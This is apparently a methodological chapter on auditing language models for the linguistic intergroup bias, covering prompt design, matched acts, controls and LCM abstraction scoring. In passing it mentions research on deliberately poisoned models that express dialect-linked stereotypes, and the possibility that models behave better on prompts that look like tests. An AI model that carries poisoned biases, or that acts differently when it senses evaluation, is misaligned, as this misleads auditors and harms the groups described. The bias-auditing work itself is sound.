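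Another experiment in the same paper suggests that detection fell because the veiled posts left a premise of their argument unstated. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, detected 23% of these posts, and 92% when the prompt also included the missing premise. The Birch reference contains even less for a classifier to detect, because it doesn't argue against anyone.

Stereotypes are closer to the LIB than hate speech is, and moderation models detect them poorly. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 12 datasets. The table gives F1 scores for five of the datasets. F1 combines the share of biased texts a detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are biased, and a perfect score is 100.

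| Dataset | Type of bias | Llama Guard 3 (8B), a moderation model | Llama 3.1 (70B), prompted | DeBERTa, trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Hate | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 92 | 100 |

Llama 3.1 did much better on stereotypes than the moderation model, but it wrongly flagged about 56% of the unbiased texts across the whole benchmark. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 22.5%, but it had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it could do worse on unfamiliar text. These results show that a detector can learn to recognize stereotypes, at least when a single text contains the whole stereotype. The tenant references don't contain a stereotype unless people already associate Birch with late payment.

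Text generated by language models can also contain stereotypes and still get low toxicity scores. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the toxicity classifier Detoxify gave low scores to the output of deliberately corrupted models. GPT-4o, used as an auditor, found stereotypes such as "unintelligent or lazy" in the same output. GPT-4o can make mistakes, so its findings are weaker evidence than human labels would be.

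Newer models still rely heavily on surface cues. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, to find passages in 50 news articles that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. Stereotyping was one of the nine categories. With ten annotated articles as examples, the best model reached an F1 score of 22 for locating the passages, while two human annotators scored 50 when compared with each other.

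On average, the models flagged an exaggerated focus on the negative in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the reference labels. Many of the passages they flagged for this had no annotator marks of any kind. Of these unmarked passages, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. A detector with this tendency could flag a blunt but accurate account of a late payment and miss "unpunctual."

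### What sentiment scores may pick up

A sentiment classifier may detect part of the LIB without measuring abstraction, because trait words often sound stronger than reports of single acts, as "is aggressive" does next to "hits." How much it detects depends on the difference in strength. Suppose each trait word adds or subtracts 2 points of sentiment and each reported event adds or subtracts 1. The Alder reference, with a good trait and a bad event, scores 2 − 1 = 1. The Birch reference, with a good event and a bad trait, scores 1 − 2 = −1. The 2-point gap favors Alder, as the LIB would predict. But if traits and events each count for 1 point, both references score 0, although the wording is just as biased.

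A sentiment gap can also appear without the LIB. If the model reported two good events and one bad one for the Alder tenant, and the reverse for the Birch tenant, the scores would again be 1 and −1. Both references would use only concrete language, so the favoritism the auditor found would be in the choice of facts.

Toxicity scores can also detect differences between groups. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) found a small but statistically significant difference in Perspective scores, which were higher for text about "they" than for text about "we." The difference could reflect a difference in abstraction, but ordinary hostility would explain it just as well.

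Some gaps in scores between groups come from the classifier itself. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Dialect can have the same effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes earlier research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. An auditor can check for the effect of naming an identity by scoring texts that differ only in the group's name. Any gap in those scores is unrelated to how the language model words its descriptions.

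### What an abstraction measure must add

Abstraction is harder to score than sentiment, so a measure of it has to provide information that toxicity and sentiment classifiers don't. Its score should at least rise when a writer turns an event into a trait, and stay about the same when the writer only picks a harsher verb. For example, "He paid the rent late" and "He dodged the rent" should get about the same score, and "He is unpunctual with the rent" should get a higher one. An auditor can test this with matched sentences whose valence people have rated. Running toxicity and sentiment classifiers on the same sentences would also directly test whether they miss abstraction, which published research has not done.

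The measure must also score praise and criticism separately. Suppose adjectives score 4 on the abstraction scale and interpretive action verbs such as "help" and "pay" score 2. Apart from their identical opening sentences, each tenant reference has one adjective and one such verb. The praise is 2 points more abstract than the criticism for the Alder tenant and 2 points less abstract for the Birch tenant. Both references average 3, so an auditor who compared only the averages would find no bias.

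The difference in abstraction between groups should remain when the auditor compares descriptions with similar sentiment scores. If it disappears, the abstraction measure may have measured little more than harsher or warmer wording, which a sentiment classifier would have detected for less money.

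## Choosing the groups, the speaker and the prompts

The villagers in the first LIB experiment raced horses for one team or the other, so the experimenters knew each villager's ingroup. A language model has no such team membership, so an auditor has to decide whose ingroup the test is about. That decision limits what the result can show.

### Four answers to the ingroup question

| Whose ingroup? | Example of a prompt | What a positive result would show | Bias tested |
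|---|---|---|---|
| An assigned persona's | "You are from Alder." | The model produces the bias when it writes as a member of a group | LIB |
| That of an unnamed "we" | "Last week, we ..." | The model words things more favorably for "we" than for "they" | LIB, with no particular group |
| The user's | "I'm from Alder." | The model's wording flatters whichever group the user belongs to | LIB on the user's behalf |
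| Nobody's | "Describe what this man from Alder did." | The model words the same acts differently for different groups, or words typical acts more abstractly | Unequal treatment of groups, or LEB |

A persona prompt comes closest to the experiments on people. The auditor tells the model that it is from Alder, has it describe people from both towns, and then repeats everything with a persona from Birch. Both personas are necessary to distinguish an LIB from a fixed preference for one town. Suppose a model has a bias index of 0.3 for Alder and 0 for Birch with either persona. With only the Alder persona, the auditor would find a gap of 0.3 in favor of the ingroup and report an LIB. With the Birch persona, the same gap favors the outgroup, so the two results average to zero.

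Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) applied this principle in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. Within a category such as nationality, they paired every identity assigned to the model with every identity assigned to the person described, and asked the model how strongly that person felt in each of 6,050 events. The pairs form a grid with the ingroup pairs on the diagonal. Comparing them with the other pairs distinguishes a persona that favors its own group from one that gives everyone high ratings. The grid also included "a person" of no stated group as a reference point.

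The persona's wording affected the size of the gap. For nationality in Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 2.40 standard deviations with a plain "You are" and up to 3.78 with stricter orders to stay in character. An auditor should try several wordings that state only group membership, such as "You are from Alder" rather than "You are proud of Alder." In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) told models that they attached "extremely more importance to Individualism" and then asked how far they agreed with individualist statements, so the prompt supplied much of the answer.

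Prompts that use "we" and "they" avoid naming a group. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are" and compared the sentiment of the results. These openings work poorly for testing abstraction because "are" is most easily followed by an adjective or noun, and both are at the abstract end of the scale, whichever group the sentence describes. An opening such as "Last week, we" lets the model use any type of word.

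Hu and colleagues also got very repetitive sentences from chat models until they added a random sentence from the web as context. Their quality filters generally removed 40–70% of the raw output. Even with a better opening, the actions attributed to "we" and "they" would still come from the model.

People tell chatbots where they are from, and a model may tailor its text to their likely preferences. The user is then the model's audience, as the fictitious Eskil was for the German students. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models the same 450 events and varied whether the user stated a political identity, an opinion, both or neither. Models that shifted toward the user's opinion didn't necessarily shift in response to the identity alone. A prompt that says "I'm from Alder" therefore tests something different from one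 that says "I'm from Alder, and people from Birch are awful."

Fu and colleagues also assigned personas to five of the models. The personas mostly changed a model's baseline and had little effect on how far the user shifted its output from there, which is a reason to vary the persona and the user's identity separately. Stating the user's group outright is also better than hinting at it. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) points out that people of any race may enjoy Japanese films or Mexican food, so a model may guess wrong from such hints.

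Without an ingroup, an auditor can't find an LIB but can still find that a model's wording favors Alder over Birch, which may be all that matters to someone from Birch. The auditor can also test for the LEB, which doesn't require an ingroup.

The closest existing design, from *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025), tests the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB). Sommerauer and colleagues asked six models to write short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who is not, and a German with an unrelated characteristic. They ran every prompt with the model as a plain AI assistant and as each of 11 personas, such as a conservative or a Baby Boomer.

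A model without a persona isn't necessarily neutral. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports ratings from models that answered as users of the Dutch urban youth vernacular Straattaal, as outsiders, or with neither persona. On five of six attributes, the ratings given with neither persona were closer to the outsiders' ratings than to the users'. A model might also treat AI systems as its own group and people as the outgroup, a possibility that *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) explores. An audit would test for this by comparing how the model describes the same act when a person does it and when an AI system does it.

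### Holding behavior constant

Suppose an auditor asks a model to write about something bad that a man from each town did. The model writes that the Alder man "forgot to return a neighbor's call" and that the Birch man "is a thief." The choice of offenses could explain this apparent LIB. The model gave the Birch man a worse offense, and English has an everyday noun for people who steal but none for people who forget to return calls. The model might describe thieves and forgetful neighbors the same way for both towns.

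Choosing theft for the Birch man may well be unfair, but it is a bias in content. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) calls this inclusion bias and distinguishes it from linguistic bias, where the same content is worded differently. The LIB is a linguistic bias, so the auditor has to decide in advance what each person did.

In a matched design, the auditor writes a fixed list of acts, half desirable and half undesirable, and gives the model each act for every group, changing only the group label. The model describes each act several times because its wording varies from run to run. Repeated descriptions don't make up for a short list, since all descriptions of an act share that act's oddities.

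Pairing good and bad acts on one theme, such as returning a borrowed ladder a day early or a week late, helps keep them from also differing in subject. People should then rate how desirable each act is and how typical it is of each group. Acts equally typical of both groups suit a test of the LIB, and acts typical of only one suit a test of the LEB. An auditor should include both kinds, because the students in Harris's scholarship experiment showed a bias only for typical behavior.

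Matching real documents can take a lot of work, as Rickman's study shows. Rickman started with London care records on 3,046 older people and had a language model correct the typing errors in each selected text, then produce a version with the person's gender swapped. Rickman excluded texts that wouldn't make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs.

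Without such pairs, it is harder to tell what the model contributed. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined summaries of people's life stories and found that they emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women. The women had told different stories, so a reader would need to compare the summaries with the interviews before attributing all of that difference to the model.

### Description, retelling or choice

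An auditor can supply the act and get a description of it in three ways:

| Format | What the model receives | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free description | A drawing of the act | No wording to copy | The model may misread the drawing |
| Retelling | A written account of the act | Works with any model and many realistic tasks | The model may copy the account |
| Forced choice | The act and four sentences, one for each step of the LCM | Needs no scoring of text | The model doesn't choose its own words |

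Free description of a drawing is closest to the second experiment by Maass and her colleagues, and many current models accept images. The auditor has to check that each text mentions the act in the drawing. An open prompt with no drawing, such as "Describe a man from Birch," also asks for a free description, but it lets the model choose the behavior.

For most audits, retelling is the most practical choice. *Increasing Group Entitativity* (Rubini, Moscatelli and Palmonari, 2007) used a similar task with people, who described how another participant had supposedly divided resources between groups. The main risk is that the model copies the account it is given. If the account reads "he stepped ahead of two people in the queue" and the model repeats the phrase, the abstraction score measures the auditor's wording. Giving the model a longer account and asking for one or two sentences forces it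 to use its own words. The auditor should also score the accounts themselves, to see how far the retellings differ from them.

Retellings can also form a chain, in which each text is the account that the next one retells. Schmidtke and Kuperman used such chains with people to study how bias spreads. A chain of model retellings could show whether a bias grows as text passes from one model to another, but only the first retelling has matched inputs. After that, the accounts of the Alder man and the Birch man may differ.

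Forced choice takes the least work. If a model's probabilities are available, the auditor doesn't need repeated answers. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, read the probability of each answer to survey questions, and the same method would work for a choice among four sentences. But sentences that differ in abstraction often differ in harshness too, and choosing a sentence is a different task from writing one. The options also reveal to the model what the auditor is varying. A well-trained model may behave best on tasks that look like tests, much as the people Maass studied controlled the rewards they gave better than their wording. Forced choice is therefore better as a cross-check than as the main measure.

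In every format, the prompt should give no sign of the experiment behind it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reran Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants agree on an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the others when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment.

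Familiar materials can have a similar effect. When given the experiment's name and an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines and in 3.8% with invented symbols. An auditor should leave the word "bias" out of the prompts and write new acts instead of reusing published ones such as the drugged horse.

### Summaries, news copy and references

People ask chatbots to condense case notes, draft news items and write references, but few ask for a description of a stranger in a queue. A matched design works for the more common tasks too, as long as the source document is the same for both groups.

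Rickman had four models summarize both versions of each care record at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. In one pair, Google's Gemma used an adjective for the man, who "is unable to meet his needs at home," and a verb for the woman with the same record, who "requires assistance with daily living activities." In another pair, the man's summary included "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19," while the woman's had "subsequent health complications."

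The second pair shows that inclusion bias can return even when the sources match, because a summary has to leave some facts out. The auditor should record which supplied facts each text mentions and compare wording only for facts that appear in both versions. Differences in what the model omits are worth reporting separately.

News stories provide plenty of material for prompts. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026) combined each news item with 42 identities and seven types of prompt, giving 294 prompts per item for each model. The identities describe the audience, so the design tests whether a model adapts to its readers. To test how a model treats the people in the news, the auditor has to change who the story is about.

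*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) replaced Donald Trump with Joe Biden throughout news articles, and vice versa, using a list of the forms each name takes. Swapping such famous people can produce a story that conflicts with the model's training data. Using private individuals from different groups avoids this problem.

References matter to the people they describe, and *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) examined gender bias in references written by language models. Much of the known bias is in the choice of traits, which an abstraction score does not measure. For example, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in letters about men. References also contain little criticism, and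 a test of the LIB needs some, so the auditor can supply one good fact and one bad fact about each candidate and require the letter to mention both.

### Traps in the prompts

Many models write praise whatever the prompt. Sommerauer and colleagues closely read 720 model-written texts and found all of them positive in tone. If every text in an audit were positive, the half of the design that covers undesirable behavior would be empty and the auditor couldn't calculate a bias index.

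Supplying a bad act in the prompt helps, but a model may still soften it. For example, it might describe a man who jumped a queue by writing "He knows what he wants and doesn't waste time", which is abstract but complimentary. People should therefore rate the valence of the texts as well as the acts. If the model softens bad acts more often for one group, the auditor should report that difference as a separate result. Deleting the softened texts would hide it.

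Refusals are a problem when they are more common in some cells than in others. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky. When the prompt named the experiment, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and 2.5% or 1.9% with one. Sommerauer and colleagues found lower but still uneven rates. For the stereotypical characteristics, Llama 3.1 8B refused 49 of about 710 prompts as a conservative and 2 of about 710 as a centrist.

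If a model refuses to describe the worst acts for one group only, the remaining acts are milder for that group, which can create a false difference between groups. An auditor should report the refusal rate for each cell and compare only acts that the model described in all cells. Dong and colleagues replaced refusals, which made up 1–2% of responses, by running the prompts again. This keeps the cells equal in size, but an auditor should still report the original refusal rate. Refusals are also easy to miss. Bose's program at first counted them as formatting errors because they contained curly apostrophes.

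Models tend to repeat trait words from the prompt. Sommerauer and colleagues had their models write about someone "with the following characteristic," which asks for a trait, and one of the characteristics, "always on time," already generalizes over many occasions. Five of the six models used negations only when the prompt said that the person did not have the characteristic, so the count of negations mostly reflected the prompt. Fu and colleagues took more care and told the model that wrote their events to avoid words such as "greedy" and "unfair." An account written for a model to retell should likewise report what someone did, where and when, without judging it.

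Group labels can be explicit, as in "a Hispanic woman," or implied by a name, as in "Ms. Garcia." Lutz and colleagues found that personas introduced by name led to less stereotyped self-descriptions than explicit labels did. A name is also more natural in a reference letter, but it may suggest age or social class, so each group needs several names. Lutz and colleagues used ten. An explicit label is better when the audit is about the label itself. Its wording matters because "an Italian man" contains an adjective and "a man from Italy" doesn't. The auditor should use one form throughout and hide the label or name before scoring.

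Prompts for other languages need more than translation. Written Chinese marks gender in the plural "they," so *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* had to include gender in its outgroup prompts. Dong and colleagues worked in six languages, translated their prompts back into English as a check and had bilingual readers correct them. But they used individualist personas only in the Western languages and collectivist personas only in the Eastern languages, so a difference between English and Korean could come from the language or the persona. To separate the two effects, a study needs to use every persona in every language.

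Raw abstraction scores shouldn't be compared across languages, since languages differ in what they express with verbs and what they express with adjectives. It's safer to compare the gap between groups within each language. Models may also change language without being asked. In the study by Lutz and colleagues, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't in English, although every prompt was. For other racial groups, the share never exceeded 0.8%. An English word list would score such texts only on the few words that matched its entries.

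### Controls

Invented groups show how the model describes groups it knows nothing about. If it has no persona and still describes people from Alder and Birch differently, the cause must be the names or chance. The auditor can check this by trying several pairs of names.

Invented groups are no longer a zero baseline once the model has a persona. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes a task in which models split ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider, with no loss to themselves. An arbitrary group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favoritism. An LIB between invented towns would therefore be a real finding about how the model handles group membership, and stereotypes about those towns couldn't explain it. But like the people in Harris's arbitrary groups, a model that favors its own group when splitting points may not show this in its wording.

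Swapping the labels checks both the prompts and the measure. Every account has to appear with each label, and if two groups appear in one prompt, each has to come first half the time. The auditor should also run the scoring tool on the accounts before any model retells them. Rickman did this with three sentiment tools and dropped one because it gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender. An abstraction measure that scores "a man from Birch" differently from "a man from Alder" would likewise create a bias that isn't in the text.

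A positive control tests whether the measure can find a bias that is known to be there. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) describes a method that could be adapted to build one. A language model rewrote 60 news articles with three types of slant at three strengths, keeping the facts the same and logging every edit. For slanted vocabulary, the three strengths were two, four and six edits.

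Liu also included the 60 unslanted articles. A positive control needs such texts because a measure that finds bias everywhere would otherwise pass. Kimi-K2.6, for example, was the best of three models at recognizing the type and direction of the slant, but it also labeled 75% of the unslanted articles as slanted.

To test the measure on slanted text in an abstraction audit, the auditor can tell the model to describe one group's good acts and the other group's bad acts as lasting traits, and everything else as single events. Someone should read a sample to confirm that the model complied. If the measure detects no bias in these texts, its failure to detect bias in the main test is no evidence that the model is fair. To see how small a bias the measure can detect, the auditor can mix these texts with ordinary ones so that a half or a quarter of the total are slanted.

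The instruction has to mention traits and events. If the auditor only asks the model to make one group look good, the model may use warmer verbs or leave out a bad act, and an abstraction measure shouldn't detect either.

### An example design

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chat model shows the LIB or the LEB when it retells events involving northern and southern Italians. The auditor starts with a survey to check that the stereotypes from the 1990s still hold, then writes accounts such as this one:

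> A man from southern Italy walked into a pharmacy in Brussels at ten past five. Two people were waiting. He went past them to the counter, asked for cough syrup, paid with a ten-euro note and left. One of the two people looked at the clock. The pharmacist served them next.

The pharmacy is in Brussels so that the man is a visitor whether he is northern or southern. The account contains no trait words, and a second version replaces "southern" with "northern." The model writes as a northerner, as a southerner or without a persona. Half of the requests read "Tell a friend what happened in two sentences," and the other half ask for a two-sentence message to a relative. The model answers each request five times, so it describes each act ten times for each combination of speaker and group.

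The LIB test uses 12 good and 12 bad acts that the survey found equally typical of both regions. The LEB test uses four acts each of hard work, materialism, hospitality and intrusiveness, and the model describes each act as done by northerners and by southerners. The auditor then repeats the LIB test with Alder and Birch as the groups. In the positive control, the model has no persona and gets only the first request. It slants its texts toward the north in one run and toward the south in another.

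| Part | Speakers or slants | Groups described | Acts | Tellings of each act | Cells | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB test | 3 | 2 | 24 | 10 | 12 | 1,440 |
| LEB test | 3 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 24 | 960 |
| Invented towns | 3 | 2 | 24 | 10 | 12 | 1,440 |
| Positive control | 2 | 2 | 24 | 5 | 8 | 480 |
| Total | | | | | 56 | 4,320 |

A cell is one combination of speaker (or slant), group and kind of act. The LIB test, for instance, has three speakers, two groups and two valences, which makes 12 cells of 120 texts each. Whether 12 acts of each valence are enough depends on how much scores vary between acts.

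The LEB test uses both personas because the traits that distinguish the two biases depend on the speaker. They are again a northerner's materialism and a southerner's hospitality for a northern speaker, and a southerner's intrusiveness and a northerner's hard work for a southern speaker.

Before the full run, the auditor should generate one telling of each act in the LIB test for every speaker and group, 144 texts in total, and read them all to check for copying, refusals and softened acts. The auditor should then run the positive control, and generate the remaining texts only if the measure can distinguish a slant toward the north from a slant toward the south.

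## Scoring abstraction from word types and word ratings

The design for northern and southern Italians produces 4,320 short texts. To compare them, the auditor has to turn each one into a number, and the usual choice is the abstraction score. Collins and Boyd give this formula for it:

> (1 × DAV + 2 × IAV + 3 × SV + 4 × ADJ + 5 × NN) ÷ (DAV + IAV + SV + ADJ + NN)

Each abbreviation stands for the number of words of one type in the text: descriptive action verbs (DAV), interpretive action verbs (IAV), state verbs (SV), adjectives (ADJ) and nouns (NN). Other words, such as "the" and "upstairs," aren't counted. A text scores 1 if its only coded words are descriptive action verbs and 4 if they are all adjectives. Researchers who don't count nouns leave out both NN terms, so their highest possible score is 4.

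The formula treats every step up the scale as equally large. As far as Collins and Boyd know, nobody has tested its weights psychometrically. Semin and Fiedler's ratings support the order of the word types on average, but they don't show that an adjective is four times as abstract as a verb like "hit."

The spacing between the weights can change a result. A text with one descriptive action verb and one adjective scores 2.5, and so does a text with one interpretive action verb and one state verb. If adjectives had a weight of 6, the first text would score 3.5 and the second would still score 2.5. An auditor should therefore report the number of words of each type next to the score, and check whether the conclusion holds under other weights. The simplest alternative is the share of coded words that are adjectives.

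Researchers also apply the scale in different ways. Some merge the verb types and others split them further, although the types usually keep the same order (Yeomans, 2021, *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language*).

### Coding by hand

Researchers originally scored all texts by hand, and they still judge computer programs by how well they match human coders. Hand coding goes roughly like this:

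1. Hide the group labels and shuffle the texts, so that the coders can't tell which group a text describes.
2. Mark the statements about the person or group in question and ignore the rest.
3. Split each sentence into units, each with a subject and one word to code.
4. Give each unit a value from 1 to 4, or to 5 if nouns count.
5. Average the values, separately for desirable and undesirable content if a text has both.
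6. Have a second coder do the same independently, measure how well the two agree, and ask an expert to settle the differences.

Coders need training, and the work is slow because they have to read every text word by word. Even trained coders don't always agree. Collins and Boyd had two people code 76 texts in which participants retold a fictional person's good and bad behavior. The coders' agreement on abstraction was 0.855 on weighted kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement on valence was 0.91 on unweighted kappa.

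The coders in *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion* agreed less. They scored five sentences from each participant about a meeting with a woman called Anita, and their average scores correlated at 0.593. The researchers had set a cutoff of 0.60 in advance, so the coders discussed six ambiguous cases. A kappa and a correlation aren't directly comparable, but an auditor can't assume that coders will agree well. Collins and Boyd's texts may have been easier to code because the participants had all read about the same 12 behaviors, as models do in a matched retelling task.

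Coders shouldn't know which group a text describes, because coding errors that depend on the group create a false difference between groups. Random errors only make a real difference harder to detect.

Suppose that a model writes these two accounts of the same good deed:

> On Monday he knocked on his neighbor's door, lifted the bags and carried them up the stairs to her flat. He helped her because he likes her. He is kind.

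> After work on Monday he carried the bags up the stairs to his neighbor's flat. He helped her because he likes her. He is kind, patient and reliable.

Coders who leave out nouns would code six words in each account, skipping "is," which only links the man to the adjectives.

| Word type | Value | Mostly acts | Mostly traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | 1 | 3 (knocked, lifted, carried) | 1 (carried) |
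| Interpretive action verb | 2 | 1 (helped) | 1 (helped) |
| State verb | 3 | 1 (likes) | 1 (likes) |
| Adjective | 4 | 1 (kind) | 3 (kind, patient, reliable) |
| Sum of values | | 12 | 18 |
| Score (sum ÷ 6) | | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The scores differ by a full point on a scale that is only three points long.

### The LCM Dictionary and the trouble with nouns

Hand coding thousands of texts is rarely practical, so several researchers have written programs that apply the same formula. *Development and examination of the linguistic category model in a computerized text* (Seih, Beier and Pennebaker, 2017) presents the one closest to the original scheme, the LCM Dictionary. Collins and Boyd report that the dictionary lists 7,489 common verbs, which Seih and colleagues took from the General Inquirer, a 1960s word list, and from a collection of about 44 million words. Coders sorted the verbs into descriptive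 action, interpretive action and state verbs, and the researchers added forms such as "makes," "made" and "making."

A program counts the verbs of each type in a text. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, counts the adjectives and nouns.

The tagger doesn't distinguish nouns that put a person in a category, such as "bully", from nouns that name things, such as "door", "bag" and "stairs". The program gives all of them a 5, the highest value on the scale, even though most nouns in a description name things.

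Each of the two accounts of the good deed contains six such nouns. The first has "Monday," "neighbor," "door," "bags," "stairs" and "flat," and the second has "work" instead of "door." None of them says what kind of man the helper is. Adding them to the formula gives:

| | Mostly acts | Mostly traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without nouns | 12 ÷ 6 = 2.0 | 18 ÷ 6 = 3.0 | 1.0 |
| With six nouns | (12 + 30) ÷ 12 = 3.5 | (18 + 30) ÷ 12 = 4.0 | 0.5 |

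Both scores go up and the gap halves, although the wording hasn't changed. In general, if nouns make up a share *p* of the coded words and the other coded words average *S*, the score is (1 − *p*)*S* + 5*p*. When two texts have the same share of nouns, the gap between their scores shrinks by that share, so if three quarters of the coded words were nouns, a quarter of the gap would be left.

Noun counts can also create a gap between groups. Suppose the verbs and adjectives average 2.0 in descriptions of both groups, but nouns make up 50% of the coded words for the first group and 60% for the second. The scores would be 3.5 and 3.8, and the auditor would report that the model describes the second group more abstractly, even though it only mentions more objects in those descriptions.

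Concrete language typically mentions objects, so this error tends to counteract the effect the auditor is looking for. "He carried a bottle of cough syrup to the pharmacy counter" has one descriptive action verb, scored 1, and five nouns, scored 5 each, for an average of 26 ÷ 6, or 4.3. "He is rude" scores 4.0 if the program ignores "is," so the program would rate a physical act as more abstract than a character trait.

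Adjectives cause a milder version of the problem. "He carried the heavy red bags up the steep stairs" contains three adjectives, all describing the bags or stairs. Even when nouns aren't counted, the sentence scores 3.25, compared with 1 if the adjectives are removed.

Collins and Boyd counted proper nouns as nouns, so each mention of "Alder" or "Birch" would add a 5. A model that names one town more often than the other would seem to describe that town's people more abstractly.

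A human coder avoids these errors by coding only words that convey something about the person. A program can come closer to this by using a parser, which identifies the grammatical links between words, to count an adjective or noun only if the sentence applies it to the person, as in "he is a bully" or "a rude man." Leaving out all nouns is simpler and is the better default for most audits. The auditor can then search separately for nouns that categorize people, such as "bully" and "thief," and count them by group.

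Seih and colleagues tested their program on texts that 130 college students had written in either the first or the third person. The third-person texts scored as more abstract, as construal-level theory predicts. This is weak support for the program. Findings that support the theory have replicated poorly, and the result might have a simpler explanation, since people writing in the third person may use a noun where they would otherwise write "I." Yeomans also thinks the sample is probably too small to establish whether the measure is valid.

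### Adding grammar

A word list also ignores the context that human coders use. *Measuring Abstract Mindsets through Syntax* (Johnson, Boghrati and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Syntax-LCM, an attempt to recover some of this context from the grammar of the sentence. Its scores came closer to hand-coded scores than a word-count version of the LCM or ratings of how concrete each word is. *Measuring Abstract Mind-Sets Through Syntax* (Johnson-Grey, Boghrati and colleagues, 2020) tested the method more fully.

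To build it, the researchers hand-coded 1,439 sentences, which Yeomans describes as being about students' daily lives. They compared the most concrete third with the most abstract third and found 22 grammatical features that distinguished them. Concrete sentences more often had a number modifying a noun, as in "two people," while abstract sentences more often used the third person. The program adds these features to the formula as though they were extra words:

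> (1 × [DAV + concrete features] + 2 × [IAV + verb features] + 3 × SV + 4 × [ADJ + adjective features]) ÷ (total number of these words and features)

In "He was rude to two people," the adjective alone would give the sentence a score of 4. The number "two" counts as one concrete feature, so if nothing else entered the formula, the score would be (1 + 4) ÷ 2, or 2.5. The adjustment is reasonable because the detail ties the rudeness to one occasion. The Syntax-LCM also leaves out nouns, so it avoids the problem with bags and stairs.

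Johnson-Grey and colleagues found that the program approximated hand-coded scores more consistently than existing programs did. Collins and Boyd report that its scores correlated more strongly with hand coding than the LCM Dictionary's did in three separate datasets, and that it explained some of the variation in hand-coded scores that the dictionary didn't. Johnson-Grey and colleagues also found that the program could distinguish texts written for a nearby reader from texts written for a distant one. Yeomans reports that this sample contained 500 sentences, again about student life. The comparison with hand coding is better evidence that the program measures abstraction, because it doesn't depend on construal-level theory.

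The third-person feature could distort scores in an audit. A model writing as a man from Alder may say "we" about Alder and "they" about Birch. If the program treats the third person as a sign of abstraction, its scores for Birch will be too high even when the verbs and adjectives are the same. Like the extra verbs in the verb intergroup bias, this error would affect a comparison of bad behavior alone more than the bias index, which is the difference between the scores for good and bad behavior. Having the model write about individuals from both towns, always as "he" or "she," would remove most of the problem.

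The Syntax-LCM is also easier to check than the LCM Dictionary because its code is public. Yeomans notes that papers using the dictionary and a tagger report the weights but don't always make clear how words were assigned to categories.

### Concreteness and specificity

An auditor can look up each word in a table of ratings instead of sorting words into types. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman published the best-known table in 2014, covering nearly 40,000 English words and two-word expressions. They asked online workers to rate how far each one refers to something people can experience directly, through the senses or action. By this definition, "jump" is concrete, while "justice" is abstract because people mostly have to explain it with other words.

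Sommerauer and colleagues scored texts generated by language models by averaging these ratings over the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each text, using a second table for longer expressions. The ratings run from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), so high numbers mean concrete language, the reverse of the abstraction score. The tables cover 84% of the words in a collection of Reddit comments.

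Collins and Boyd stress that the LCM measures something other than concreteness in this sense. A table of word ratings doesn't show whether a description turns behavior into a trait. "Bully" and "thief" are easy to picture, though both generalize about a person, while "he considered her offer" reports a single act that is hard to picture.

The two methods even score ordinary objects in opposite directions. "Bags" makes a text more concrete in an average of word ratings, because people can see and touch bags. When the LCM Dictionary counts nouns, "bags" adds a 5, the value for maximum abstraction. A model that mentions more objects when it writes about one group would therefore seem more concrete by the ratings and more abstract by the LCM Dictionary.

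The raters also saw each word on its own, so a word with several meanings gets only one rating. Yeomans gives "bank" and "like" as examples. The word "concrete" has a rating of 4.59, presumably because the raters were thinking of the building material.

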